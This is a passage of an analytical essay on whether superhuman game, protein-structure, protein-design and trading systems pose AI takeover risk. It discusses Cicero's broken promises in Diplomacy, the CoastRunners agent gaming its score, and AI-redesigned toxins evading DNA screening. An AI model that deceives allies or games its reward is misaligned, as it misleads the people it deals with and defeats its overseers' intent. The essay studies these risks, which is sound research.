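where T is the time between actions, 0.133 seconds, and γ is the factor by which a reward loses weight with each step of delay. A γ of 0.9993 gives a horizon of about three minutes. When Berner and colleagues lengthened it to between 6 and 12 minutes, the agent won more often, so it had learned actions that pay off minutes later. Well-trained habits could produce the same improvement without any planning.

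### Cicero and the question of deception

Diplomacy comes closer to politics than any of these games. Seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. Each turn they negotiate in private and then move at the same time, and no agreement is binding. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, a Meta agent that negotiates in ordinary English.

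Cicero combines a planner with a language model. The planner predicts what every player will do, given the board and the conversations so far, and chooses Cicero's own moves. It then passes the language model an "intent", a set of moves for Cicero and for the player it is addressing. The language model, trained on messages from 40,408 human games, writes a message that matches the intent. Filters remove messages that make no sense, contradict the intent or give away too much.

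Self-play alone would not have been enough. Meta's researchers had found that a self-play algorithm that was superhuman in two-player versions of Diplomacy did poorly in games with several humans, even without any conversation, because it learned habits that human allies did not share. Cicero's planner therefore assumes that players balance their own advantage against what people usually do. In simplified form, it gives each action a probability proportional to

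τ · e^(Q/λ)

Here τ is the probability that a model of human play assigns to the action, Q is how much the action is worth to the player, and λ sets how much weight the model of human play gets. Suppose an ally has promised not to attack, the model of human play gives a 20 per cent chance of an attack, and attacking would be worth one point more than keeping the promise. The predicted chance of an attack is then 22 per cent if λ is 10, and 65 per cent if λ is 0.5. Cicero relies on this calculation, rather than a separate lie detector, to judge whether an ally would gain by breaking a promise.

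Cicero played 40 games in an online Diplomacy league with short negotiation periods and sent 5,277 messages. Its average score was 25.8 per cent, compared with 12.4 per cent for its 82 opponents. It ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who had played more than one game, and second of the 19 who had played at least five. Cicero was a strong player but not the best in the league, and Diplomacy has no result comparable to Niemeijer's defeat at Stratego.

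Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as largely honest, because its messages about the current turn reflected the moves it planned when it sent them. Critics have accused it of deceiving its allies, citing promises it made and broke. Both descriptions can be accurate, because Cicero recalculated its plan whenever it sent or received a message. It could offer support it planned to give, then change its plan after a new message and attack the same player that turn. When it chose its final moves, it gave expected gain much more weight than consistency with the conversation. Some messages also contradicted its plans outright, which Bakhtin and colleagues treat as errors.

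The disagreement is therefore partly about whether deception requires an intention to mislead when the message is sent. Cicero's planner considered only how messages would affect the current turn, so it was not built to win a player's trust in one year of the game and betray them in the next, though that distinction may not matter to the player it betrays. Meta deceived the players more directly by not telling them that one of the participants was an AI, and none of their messages during play suggested that they had noticed.

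Unlike the other agents, Cicero had a language model first trained on text from the internet, so the model probably contained some knowledge of money, governments and computers. Cicero still fell short of strategic awareness, because its planner used none of that knowledge. The planner compared moves on the Diplomacy map by their value in the game, and the language model put the planner's choices into words.

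### Agents that learn their own world models

AlphaZero needs the rules of chess to search. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, which learns a substitute for the rules. One part of its network turns the current board or screen into a list of numbers. Another takes those numbers and a possible action, and predicts the next list and any reward. A third estimates how good the predicted situation is and which actions look promising. MuZero then searches over the predicted situations much as AlphaZero does.

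In training, MuZero predicts a stretch of a real game step by step and reduces its errors in the rewards, the estimated values and the probabilities of its own actions. It isn't trained to predict what the next screen will look like. Its world model covers only the game, and even within the game, training doesn't encourage it to represent anything that doesn't affect the score.

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested how well MuZero's learned models predict rewards in *What model does MuZero learn?*. They trained 80 MuZero agents on three simple tasks: balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout. They compared the reward each agent's model predicted for a series of actions with the actual reward. The errors grew as the actions differed more from MuZero's own play. Search still helped MuZero, partly because search favours familiar actions, for which the model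 is more accurate.

The model's predictions are least accurate in unfamiliar play, which makes it harder for an agent to come up with a radically new plan, such as gaining resources by a route that never occurred in training. However, the tests covered small tasks, and a model trained on a wider range of experience may encounter fewer unfamiliar situations.

The Dreamer agents use models that predict future observations as well as rewards, so they also learn features of the game that don't affect the score. The third version, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), was the first agent to collect diamonds in the building game Minecraft from scratch, without learning from human games. Experienced players take about 20 minutes to collect diamonds.

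Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, went further with Dreamer 4, which got diamonds in Minecraft without practising in the game. Getting a diamond takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions in a row. Dreamer 4 first learned to predict the game from recorded videos, some of which included the players' mouse and keyboard actions. It then learned to imitate those actions and to predict rewards. Finally, it practised inside its own predictions, becoming more likely to take actions that led to more predicted reward than expected.

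Most of this progress has been in methods that work for many games, but agents are still trained separately for each game. Dreamer 3 used the same default settings in Minecraft as elsewhere, and Sokota and colleagues used the techniques behind Ataraxos to build separate agents for three other games. Some single agents can play many games, but they tend to start from general models. DeepMind's SIMA 2, announced in November 2025, builds on the company's language model Gemini and can follow some instructions in games it never trained on. Hafner and colleagues suggest that later versions of Dreamer could also learn general knowledge of the world from web videos, and a model with that knowledge would no longer be limited to a game.

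### A wrong objective inside a game

Agents like these can pursue the wrong goal competently. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an agent was trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and OpenAI assumed that a high score would mean a good race. The agent instead found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there to hit them repeatedly. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

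Nobody was harmed, because the agent could only steer a boat in a video game. The same mistake in a real ferry's controls would create a serious risk of an accident, even if the software understood nothing about its owners or their power to switch it off. Limiting what an agent can do therefore protects people from bad objectives as well as bad skills, but only while the limits remain in place.

### Whether strategic skill carries over

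None of these agents has turned its skill into strategic success in the real world. They struggled with much smaller changes, such as new maps, revised rules and opponents who had studied them. Their methods, however, have been used elsewhere. Strategy Robot, a company Sandholm founded, applies techniques from his laboratory to defence and intelligence, according to Technology Networks' *"Superhuman" AI Plays Five Pros Off the Poker Table*. The code written specifically for Pluribus's poker play may not be used for defence work. Scientific American's *Humans Fold* gives the civilian example of candidates in a crowded election, who might use such methods to decide how much to spend on advertising in each state. In both cases, people choose the problem and act on the answer.

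The methods also need a simulator for training, and Sokota and colleagues call them promising only for problems where people can build a fast, accurate one. Flight physics can be simulated this way, and drones trained in simulation have flown well in reality. Nobody has a comparable simulator of a war or an election, where the outcome depends on what millions of people believe and on actions that no rulebook lists.

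The evidence that these agents' skills do not carry over to real strategy is about as strong as it could be. Ataraxos cannot receive a description of a real army, and it can output only arrangements and moves of Stratego pieces. For the same reason, its failure to conduct real strategy is little evidence about whether strategic skill can generalise. Researchers would have to test that on a system that can take in both the game and the world. Cicero is the closest of these agents to such a system, but its planner considered only moves in the game of Diplomacy.

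## Protein structure predictors and protein design models

AlphaFold is a harder case than any game-playing agent because scientific research is on Carlsmith's list of power-granting tasks, and millions of researchers use AlphaFold's predictions. If AlphaFold poses no takeover risk, that can't be because its subject is unimportant.

Proteins carry out most of the functions of living cells. Each protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can easily read the order of the amino acids from DNA, but finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans et al., 2021) reports that laboratories had worked out the structures of about 100,000 proteins, out of billions of known sequences. Trying every possible shape on a computer is not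 feasible, because a typical protein could take 10³⁰⁰ shapes, according to a 1969 estimate cited in DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020).

### From a sequence to a structure

AlphaFold 2 takes a protein's sequence and searches databases for evolutionarily related proteins. It lines up their sequences so that matching positions share a column. If any of these proteins have known structures, it can use a few of those too.

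Related proteins are informative because amino acids that touch tend to change together. Suppose most related proteins have a positive charge at position 20 and a negative charge at position 75, but in a few species both charges are reversed. The two positions are probably in contact, since a change at only one would have broken the attraction between them. Biologists began trying to use these correlations in the 1990s, but for a long time they could not tell direct contacts from indirect effects.

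AlphaFold's network holds the aligned sequences in one table and information about every pair of positions in another. The pair table works as a rough map of which parts of the protein lie close together. Each of the network's 48 blocks updates both tables, using each one to revise the other.

The map also has to be geometrically consistent. If amino acid A is 5 ångströms (0.5 nanometres) from B, and B is 5 ångströms from C, then A and C can be at most 10 ångströms apart. Each block therefore revises the entry for A and C using the entries that link each of them to B, and does the same with every other amino acid in B's place.

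The last part of the network turns the map into coordinates. It treats each amino acid as a small rigid piece that can float freely. All the pieces start at the same point, facing the same way, and the network moves and rotates them in several rounds. The chain can break during this process, so the network can correct one region without moving the rest. The whole network then runs again several times, each time taking its previous output as input.

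Jumper and colleagues trained a separate coordinate-producing module for each block of the network to see how a structure develops. The network reached the final structure of one bacterial protein within its first few layers, but it kept rearranging the pieces of ORF8, a protein from the virus that causes Covid-19, through nearly all of its layers.

AlphaFold 2 outputs the position of every atom except hydrogen, along with a confidence score for each amino acid. The score, pLDDT, is the network's estimate of how well its prediction would do on a test called LDDT. As *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions* explains, this test takes the pairs of atoms that are close together in the real structure and checks whether the prediction puts them at nearly the same distance from each other:

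LDDT = (f(0.5) + f(1) + f(2) + f(4)) / 4

Here f(d) is the percentage of those distances predicted to within d ångströms of their true values. DeepMind classes a pLDDT of 90 or more as very high confidence, 70 to 90 as high, 50 to 70 as low, and below 50 as very low. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.76 across 10,795 protein chains newer than the training data.

DeepMind trained the network mainly on structures from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimental results, and penalised it for putting atoms in the wrong place. DeepMind also hid parts of the aligned sequences and had the network fill them in. The researchers then used the network to predict about 350,000 more structures, kept the high-confidence predictions, and trained a new network on both these and the experimental structures. Training took about 11 days. The finished network takes around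 a minute on one graphics processor to predict the structure of a protein of 384 amino acids.

### The CASP14 result

Since 1994, researchers have tested prediction methods in CASP, a contest held every two years. The organisers collect proteins whose structures laboratories have just solved or are still solving, and give the teams only the sequences. Assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental structures without knowing which team made which prediction.

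The main score is the global distance test, or GDT. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, who were among the assessors in 2020, explain how it works. The predicted structure is laid over the real one as closely as possible, and one carbon atom in each amino acid serves as its marker. The score is

GDT = (P(1) + P(2) + P(4) + P(8)) / 4

where P(d) is the percentage of markers that lie within d ångströms of their true positions. If 70 per cent are within 1 ångström, 90 per cent within 2, 98 per cent within 4 and all of them within 8, the score is 89.5. Very roughly, a score of 20 means a random guess, 50 means that the overall fold is right, and anything above 80 means that most details are right too.

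At CASP14 in 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 overall and 87.0 on the hardest class of proteins. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, informally considers a score of about 90 competitive with experiment. Lupas and colleagues say predictions match experimental models above 95, but they also describe AlphaFold's median as within the experimental range. AlphaFold's median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method.

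AlphaFold's results were so good that one assessor, Lupas, suspected cheating. His group had failed for almost ten years to solve the structure of a protein from a heat-loving microbe. They had the experimental data but needed a good approximate model to interpret it. They entered the protein in the contest because nobody could have looked up the answer. AlphaFold's model scored about 80, compared with about 55 for its nearest rivals, and was accurate enough for the group to solve the structure.

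AlphaFold competed in this contest against teams of experts who had their own programs, so "superhuman" means something slightly different here than in chess. No person can work out the structure of a protein of several hundred amino acids in their head. Lupas and colleagues wonder whether the problem was too hard for human minds, and compare biologists' position with that of chess players. Laboratory experiments are still the standard, however, and AlphaFold was trained on decades of their results. It is also much less accurate when it can find fewer than about 30 related sequences.

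### AlphaFold 3 and the models of 2026

AlphaFold 2 was designed for proteins, but proteins usually act by binding to something else, such as DNA or a drug. AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure of the whole combination. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes how it uses diffusion, a method also used to generate images, instead of positioning amino acids as separate floating pieces, as AlphaFold 2 did.

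In training, the program takes the true atomic positions x and adds random noise:

x + σ · ε

Here ε is a set of random displacements and σ sets their size. The network learns to recover x from the noisy version. It has to learn how neighbouring atoms fit together when σ is small, and the overall shape when σ is large. To make a prediction, AlphaFold 3 starts with pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by a pair map like the one in AlphaFold 2. Different starting noise can give different structures, so users typically generate several and keep the one with the highest confidence.

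A network trained this way tends to generate plausible structures for parts of a protein that have no fixed shape. Abramson and colleagues largely fixed this by adding predictions from an earlier AlphaFold to the training data, because the earlier version predicted these regions as long, loose loops. AlphaFold 3 then beat specialised programs at almost every kind of combination they tested. On structures of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, it did worse than the best entry that had help from human experts.

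By late 2026, AlphaFold 3 was no longer the best structure predictor available. In February, Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that grew out of DeepMind, presented a system that more than doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on drug-like molecules and binding sites unlike those in its training data. Callaway and Naddaf (2026) report in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* that ESMFold2, an open-source model from the research institute Biohub, also outperforms AlphaFold 3, and that its makers used it to predict 1.1 billion structures. At CASP17 in November, a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories. According to Mao and Yang (2026) in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, the team's program runs several prediction engines side by side and selects the best of their structures. General models have begun to predict structures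 too. Zheng (2026) found in *Dream-Folding-Bench* that coding agents do this fairly well if they can consult protein databases.

In August 2026, Randolph reported in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that DeepMind had dissolved the team. Moult was not surprised, because he thought the team had done what it set out to do. But he pointed out that many proteins switch between several shapes as they work, and that predicting those changes is one of several unsolved problems.

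### No plan and no action

AlphaFold receives a description of molecules and returns a predicted structure with confidence scores. It does not choose which protein to study, cannot order an experiment to check its answer, and retains nothing from earlier requests.

AlphaFold repeatedly revises its guess at a protein's structure. Unlike the positions a chess engine searches, these guesses don't represent the results of actions AlphaFold might take, so it fits Carlsmith's definition of a planner poorly. Treating it as an agent with an objective doesn't help us predict its behaviour any better than treating it as a program that estimates structures.

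Hidden planning is also less likely here than in a chess network. Leela's network learned to look ahead because good chess moves depend on what happens next. A protein's shape depends on chemistry and evolution, so AlphaFold would not predict it better by looking ahead at the effects of its predictions. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on structures that laboratories had already determined, which its predictions could not change. DeepMind then used the first network's predictions to train a second network, but did not reward the first for how the second turned out.

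AlphaFold's world model is also limited to molecules. Its inputs include amino acids, related sequences and atomic coordinates, but nothing about laboratories, money or the people who run the servers. It therefore falls far short of strategic awareness, even though its subject matters much more than chess.

### Physics or patterns

Researchers disagree about how well AlphaFold and similar systems model even molecules. The models may have learned the forces that hold molecules together, or they may mostly recognise arrangements that resemble their training data. *AlphaInterp*, a study of AlphaFold 3's internals, explains that the difference matters to biologists because many other tools build on AlphaFold and may inherit its limits.

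Some evidence suggests that AlphaFold 2 learned some physics. Jumper and colleagues found that it predicts hydrogen bonds correctly without any built-in rule for forming them. It also predicted the correct shape of one protein's zinc-binding site, although it had no way to represent the zinc ion.

In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested this more directly by making changes that should stop a molecule from binding. They used AlphaFold 3 and three similar models, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. Their main example was CDK2, a human protein that binds ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. They replaced all eleven amino acids that hold the ATP in place, in three different ways, and had the models predict where the ATP would go. They also ran physical simulations of the altered proteins.

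| Change to the binding site | Probability that ATP stays bound, in simulation | Where the models put the ATP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | In the site (all four models) |
| All eleven replaced with the smallest amino acid | 0.42 | In the site, in much the same position (all four) |
| All eleven replaced with a bulky, water-repelling one | 0.00 | Entirely in the site (two), or shifted but still drawn to it (two) |
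| Each replaced with one of contrasting size and polarity | 0.00 | In the original site, with little change |

The models' prediction for the smallest amino acid is not clearly wrong, since the ATP also stayed bound for much of the simulation. The other two changes are much stronger evidence of error. Bulky amino acids should have filled the space completely, and some models placed atoms on top of one another. Three of the four models made the same mistake with a second protein that was not in their training data, while RoseTTAFold All-Atom failed to place the molecule correctly even before any changes.

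Masters and colleagues then repeated the test with AlphaFold 3 on 285 combinations of a protein and a small molecule. More than half of the molecules that it had originally placed correctly stayed in the same position after the researchers destroyed the binding site. Even among predictions with a confidence score above 80, AlphaFold 3 still put the molecule in its original position 42 to 52 per cent of the time, depending on the change, compared with 78 per cent for the unaltered proteins.

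The likely cause is that a protein with a few changed amino acids has the same relatives as the original, so the search for relatives gives the model nearly the same input and the model gives nearly the same answer. But the models did take some account of chemistry. When the researchers gave the ATP more and more positive charge, which should have repelled it from the site, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 eventually moved it part of the way out. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* has since reported related failures in predicting the shapes of proteins themselves.

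Lupas and colleagues think that whether AlphaFold understands folding is largely a semantic question, because it gets the structures right. That is reasonable for natural proteins, which evolved and usually have relatives. It is less reasonable for drug designers, whose molecules may be unlike anything in the training data. A confident but wrong prediction could waste years of work, and Masters and colleagues advise checking important predictions with physical simulations or experiments.

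Whether a model has learned physics matters much less for takeover risk. A model that had learned physics perfectly would predict molecules better, but it would still represent nothing about the people who use it.

### How much power a structure confers

AlphaFold has been useful. According to Isomorphic Labs, more than 3 million researchers in over 190 countries have used its free database. Randolph reports that their projects include work towards a malaria vaccine and hardier crops. Two of AlphaFold's creators, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

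The effect on medicine has been slower. In November 2026, Isomorphic Labs (2026) raised $5 billion and reported positive results from preclinical work, the stage before tests on people. Six years after CASP14, its first drug programmes had still not reached clinical trials. The company says that knowing structures was not enough for drug discovery. Its newer system also predicts how strongly a molecule will bind and finds sites on a protein where a drug could attach. Researchers still have to choose a disease mechanism to target, make the molecule, and test whether it is safe and works.

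A simple formula shows why speeding up one step may change little. If that step takes up a share s of a project's time and becomes k times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − s + s/k)

If finding a structure takes a tenth of a project's time, a model that makes this step a thousand times faster speeds up the whole project by a factor of only 1.11. If the step takes nine tenths of the time, the factor is about 9.9. Some projects do resemble the second case, as Lupas's group found after its lost decade. But once the structure is available, the project's speed depends on the remaining steps, which people still carry out.

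AlphaFold fails Carlsmith's capability condition despite its superhuman skill because it automates only one step of research. Access to its predictions alone gives nobody much power, since millions of others have the same free database. The Nobel Prize and billions of dollars associated with structure prediction went to people and companies that could turn predictions into reputation or products.

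A stronger objection is that Carlsmith lets many smaller systems meet the capability condition together. Isomorphic Labs already combines several predictive models with AI agents that reason about biology. If such a combination automated most drug research, the capability condition would no longer exclude it. The predictive models would still lack objectives and strategic awareness, so any takeover risk would come from the agents.

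### Models that design proteins

Design models work in the opposite direction. The user specifies what a protein should do, such as attach to a certain molecule on a cancer cell, and the model proposes a sequence. Several widely used design models borrow methods from AlphaFold. Biohub's researchers used ESMFold2 to design antibodies and other proteins that bind to targets involved in cancer and immune disorders, and a high proportion of the designs worked in the laboratory. General-purpose models have recently begun to design working proteins too.

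A design program can come closer to planning than AlphaFold does. It may generate many candidate sequences, predict how each would behave, and keep the best. Like a chess engine, it has an objective, a model and a way to choose between options, so some design programs might count as planners on Carlsmith's broad definition. But they choose only among sequences, and their models cover only molecules. A program searching for a tightly binding protein cannot evaluate options such as buying more computers or deceiving the person who requested the design.

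The person using the model may have bad intentions, however. The knowledge that helps a researcher design a medicine can also help someone design a toxin or make a virus more dangerous, and the model would have no preference between these uses.

### Misuse and the screening of DNA orders

In 2025, the research institute RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published an index of the risks from AI-enabled biological tools. The researchers found 1,131 tools in eight categories, from protein engineering to vaccine design, and closely assessed 57 of the most advanced (Zakaria, 2026, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*). They scored each one on the capabilities it would offer for misuse, and on how mature and available it was.

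RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 tools red, meaning that they call for action, and 15 amber, meaning that they need further case-by-case assessment. The other 29 needed no immediate action. Some of the red tools can predict which mutations might help a dangerous virus escape the immune system, information that a vaccine designer would also want.

More than 60 per cent of the red tools are open source, and Zakaria points out that nobody can recall a tool after its release. Developers in 24 countries made the 57 tools, often with modest computing power, so controls on advanced chips may not affect them. According to *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a summary of that year's International AI Safety Report, only 3 per cent of 375 biological AI tools have any safeguards.

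The index measures what the tools could contribute to an attack, not how likely an attack is. Someone with a harmful design would still need the skill and equipment to produce it. Specialised tools are also often hard to use, though this may matter less as general models learn to operate them. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that combining the two may create risks that neither poses alone.

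A design also has to become a physical molecule, and for most people this means ordering DNA from a manufacturer. Many manufacturers use software to check whether an order matches a known dangerous protein. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian et al., 2025) tested whether AI redesign could get harmful proteins past this check. The study used open-source design models to generate about 76,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins, entirely on computers. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reports that the software caught nearly all of the original proteins but missed many of the variants.

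Before publishing, the researchers worked with the companies to fix the software, and the updated versions missed only about 3 per cent of the variants. The team made none of the proteins, so it is unclear how many of the variants, including those the software missed, would still have been harmful.

The study therefore found a weakness in the screening, but it did not show that anyone could have built a weapon by exploiting it. James Diggans of the DNA company Twist Bioscience, one of Wittmann's co-authors, said that "close to zero" people have tried to produce malicious proteins. That record is reassuring, but a single successful attempt could do great harm, and better design models may lead more people to try.

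Screening and proposals to restrict who can download the riskiest tools both address the human customer, who is the source of the danger from these models. The models can raise misuse risk by giving a malicious person abilities that once took years of experiments to acquire. They pose no takeover risk, because a model that designs a dangerous protein has no goal that the protein could serve and no representation of the people it could harm.

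## Trading algorithms

Money is the most convertible form of power, since its owner can turn it into computers, expert staff, advertising or political access. A program that earns a lot of money therefore works in a domain that grants power. Trading algorithms also act on the world directly. AlphaFold's predictions have no effect until a researcher uses them, but a trading algorithm buys and sells with real money, and nobody approves the individual trades. If these algorithms pose no takeover risk, the reason must be something other than their domain or an inability to act on the world.

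### How the algorithms trade

Most stock exchanges run on an order book, a list of offers to buy and sell. A trader adds to the book with a limit order, which states a price and a number of shares (Rao 2022, Stanford University lecture slides). A trader in a hurry instead sends a market order, which accepts the best offers already on the book. The bid is the highest price any buyer offers, the ask is the lowest price any seller will accept, and the mid-price is halfway between them.

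Market-making algorithms post a bid and an ask at the same time. They earn the gap between the two prices, called the spread, when they buy from one trader and sell to another, but between the two trades they hold shares that may lose value. *Dealing with the Inventory Risk. A solution to the market making problem* (2011) describes this trade-off.

Execution algorithms carry out someone else's decision to trade. If a pension fund put a million shares on sale at once, it would use up the best bids and have to accept lower and lower prices. The algorithm divides the sale into small orders and spreads them over hours or days. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026) points out that when several algorithms trade the same asset, each one's schedule still changes the prices the others get.

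Prediction algorithms search past data for patterns that tend to precede price changes. Each pattern may be only slightly better than a coin toss as a predictor. If a bet wins a dollar 51 per cent of the time and loses a dollar otherwise, ten thousand independent bets earn $200 on average, with a typical variation of $100 either way. A million such bets earn $20,000 on average, with a typical variation of only $1,000, so a loss is almost impossible.

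Engineers can build any of these algorithms with reinforcement learning, in which the program finds its own strategy by trial and error. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) contrasts this with older algorithmic trading, which automated only the execution of human decisions. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) report in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning.

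### A market maker's view of the world

Avellaneda and Stoikov (2008), in *High-frequency trading in a limit order book*, derived a rule for market makers that much later work builds on. The dealer first calculates a reservation price, which is what a share is worth to this dealer given the shares it already holds:

r = s − qγσ²(T − t)

Here s is the mid-price, q is the number of shares the dealer holds (negative if the dealer owes shares), γ is the dealer's aversion to risk, σ measures how much the price fluctuates, and T − t is the time left between the current time t and the end of the trading session T. A dealer with too many shares values the next one at less than the mid-price, and the gap is wider when the price is more volatile or more of the session remains.

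The dealer then sets a bid and an ask on either side of r, separated by a spread of

γσ²(T − t) + (2/γ) ln(1 + γ/k)

where k describes how quickly trades dry up as the dealer's offers move away from the mid-price.

Avellaneda and Stoikov's simulations used a mid-price of $100, with σ = 2, γ = 0.1, k = 1.5 and a session of length 1. At the start of the session, a dealer with no shares has a reservation price of $100 and a spread of $1.69, so it bids $99.15 and asks $100.85. If it holds two shares, its reservation price falls by 2 × 0.1 × 4 × 1 = 0.80 to $99.20, so it bids $98.35 and asks $100.05. Its ask is then 5 cents above the mid-price and its bid is $1.65 below, so in this model its next trade is 11 times as likely to be a sale as a purchase. The dealer therefore tends to sell the shares without predicting anything about the company.

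In 1,000 simulated sessions, this strategy earned less on average than one that ignored the dealer's inventory, but its results varied less, which is the formula's purpose.

The formula does not represent companies, news or other traders. It assumes that the price moves at random, and Avellaneda and Stoikov state that the dealer has no opinion about which way it will go. *Market Making under a Weakly Consistent Limit Order Book Model* (2019) notes that the model also leaves out the exchange's minimum price step, the queue of earlier orders at the same price, order sizes and fees. Practical systems add many of these details, and some add forecasts, but an algorithm can make money from thousands of human traders without representing people at all.

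Whether such an algorithm plans is debatable. Avellaneda and Stoikov worked out the best response to every future situation in advance, and the running program only uses that solution to calculate its quotes. It might still count as planning under Carlsmith's broad test, because treating it as a dealer trying to earn money at low risk predicts those quotes very well.

### What trading earns

The fastest algorithms make money by racing each other. When a share's price changes on one exchange, offers at the old price remain on other exchanges for an instant. One firm tries to accept such an offer before the firm that made it can withdraw it. Ordinary market data record only the winner, so Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, used the messages firms sent to the London Stock Exchange, which include failed attempts. The sample held 2.2 billion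 messages from 43 trading days in 2015, according to a summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

Shares in each of the largest companies had about one race a minute. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, too short for any person to take part. The average race was worth half a tick, which is half the smallest amount by which the price can change. But races were so frequent that Aquilina and colleagues estimated their total value across the world's stock markets at about $5 billion a year. Lime's *So, How Do You Measure the High-Frequency Trading Arms Race?* gives the range of their estimates as $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending on the assumptions. Six firms accounted for more than 80 per cent of the wins and losses.

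The Medallion fund, run by the American firm Renaissance Technologies, is the best-known success of statistical prediction. Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims* reports that its returns averaged 66 per cent a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, with no losing year on that measure. The fund is secretive, so these figures come from a 2019 book by the journalist Gregory Zuckerman. Fortune (2024) gives an average of almost 40 per cent a year after fees from 1988 to 2023.

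The money made people at the firm powerful. Jim Simons, who founded it, had an estimated $31.8 billion when he died in 2024, and up to three of his colleagues also became billionaires. Simons and his staff chose the data, wrote the programs and changed those that stopped working, so Medallion's record reflects their work as well as the performance of the algorithms.

Trading algorithms are clearly superhuman in speed, but not clearly in judgement. In a theoretical model from NBER conference slides, the most sophisticated human traders always outperform algorithms that learn from market prices. Those prices reflect the skill of average traders, and the best humans also have private information that the algorithms lack.

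### Why the profits do not compound without limit

Medallion's compound growth rate was 63.3 per cent a year, according to CXO Advisory. At that rate, $100 million would become about $1.8 trillion in 20 years. Over the full 31 years, it would become nearly $400 trillion, more than all the companies on the world's stock exchanges are worth. The average of Medallion's yearly returns, 66 per cent, would give about $2.5 trillion in 20 years, but an average overstates growth when returns vary.

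Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund had earned about $100 billion in trading profits by 2019, mostly for the firm's employees, according to The Economist's *A life's rich tapestry*. It closed to outside investors long ago, and it seems to pay out large sums every year to stay the same size, according to *Renaissance*, from the investment blog The 7 Circles. The managers evidently thought the strategy could not use much more money.

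Suppose a strategy can absorb only $10 billion. It then earns at most about $6.6 billion a year, no matter how rich its owner becomes. An owner who starts with $100 million reaches the limit in the tenth year. After 20 years the owner has about $82 billion if the money above the limit sits idle, roughly a thirtieth of what the strategy would have produced without a limit.

The main cause of such limits is market impact. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down, so a large trader gets a worse price than a small one. Researchers disagree about exactly how the price shift depends on the order's size, but Avellaneda and Stoikov cite one estimate in which it grows with the square root. The table assumes that an algorithm predicts a share will rise by 10 cents, that buying 10,000 shares raises the price by 2 cents, and that every share in the order costs the higher price.

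| Shares bought | Price shift | Gain left per share | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2 cents | 8 cents | $800 |
| 40,000 | 4 cents | 6 cents | $2,400 |
| 90,000 | 6 cents | 4 cents | $3,600 |
| 160,000 | 8 cents | 2 cents | $3,200 |
| 250,000 | 10 cents | 0 | 0 |

The prediction is equally good in every row. Beyond a certain size, an order moves the price by more than the prediction is worth.

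Competition is another limit, because when several firms find the same pattern, their trades move the price before any of them can profit much from it. In the speed races, a firm can profit only from orders that slower firms have left on the order book, so a firm that doubles its computer's speed may take a larger share of the $5 billion but does little to increase the total. Firms are also limited to the money they own or can borrow, and lenders tend to ask for more collateral just when markets turn against the borrower.

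The profit from a trading algorithm belongs to the firm, which holds the exchange account in its own name. The firm's managers decide whether to reinvest the money, pay it out or switch the program off. An algorithm that can only place and cancel orders can use the money only for more trades.

None of these limits would hold for every AI system. When a strategy can't profitably absorb more money, its owner can look for another strategy, start a company or buy influence. An AI system that could do the same would escape the limits on any one strategy, but it would need a much wider range of skills than trading requires.

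### The crash of 6 May 2010 and Knight Capital

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell almost 1,000 points below its opening level, mostly within minutes, and then quickly recovered most of the loss. In September 2010 the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission published a joint report that traced the crash to a large sale in a nervous market. An investment firm had used an execution algorithm to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The algorithm was programmed to target 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

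High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and soon began passing them back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This raised trading volume, so the execution algorithm sold faster, even though the extra volume did not come from investors who wanted to keep the contracts. The algorithm finished selling in about 20 minutes.

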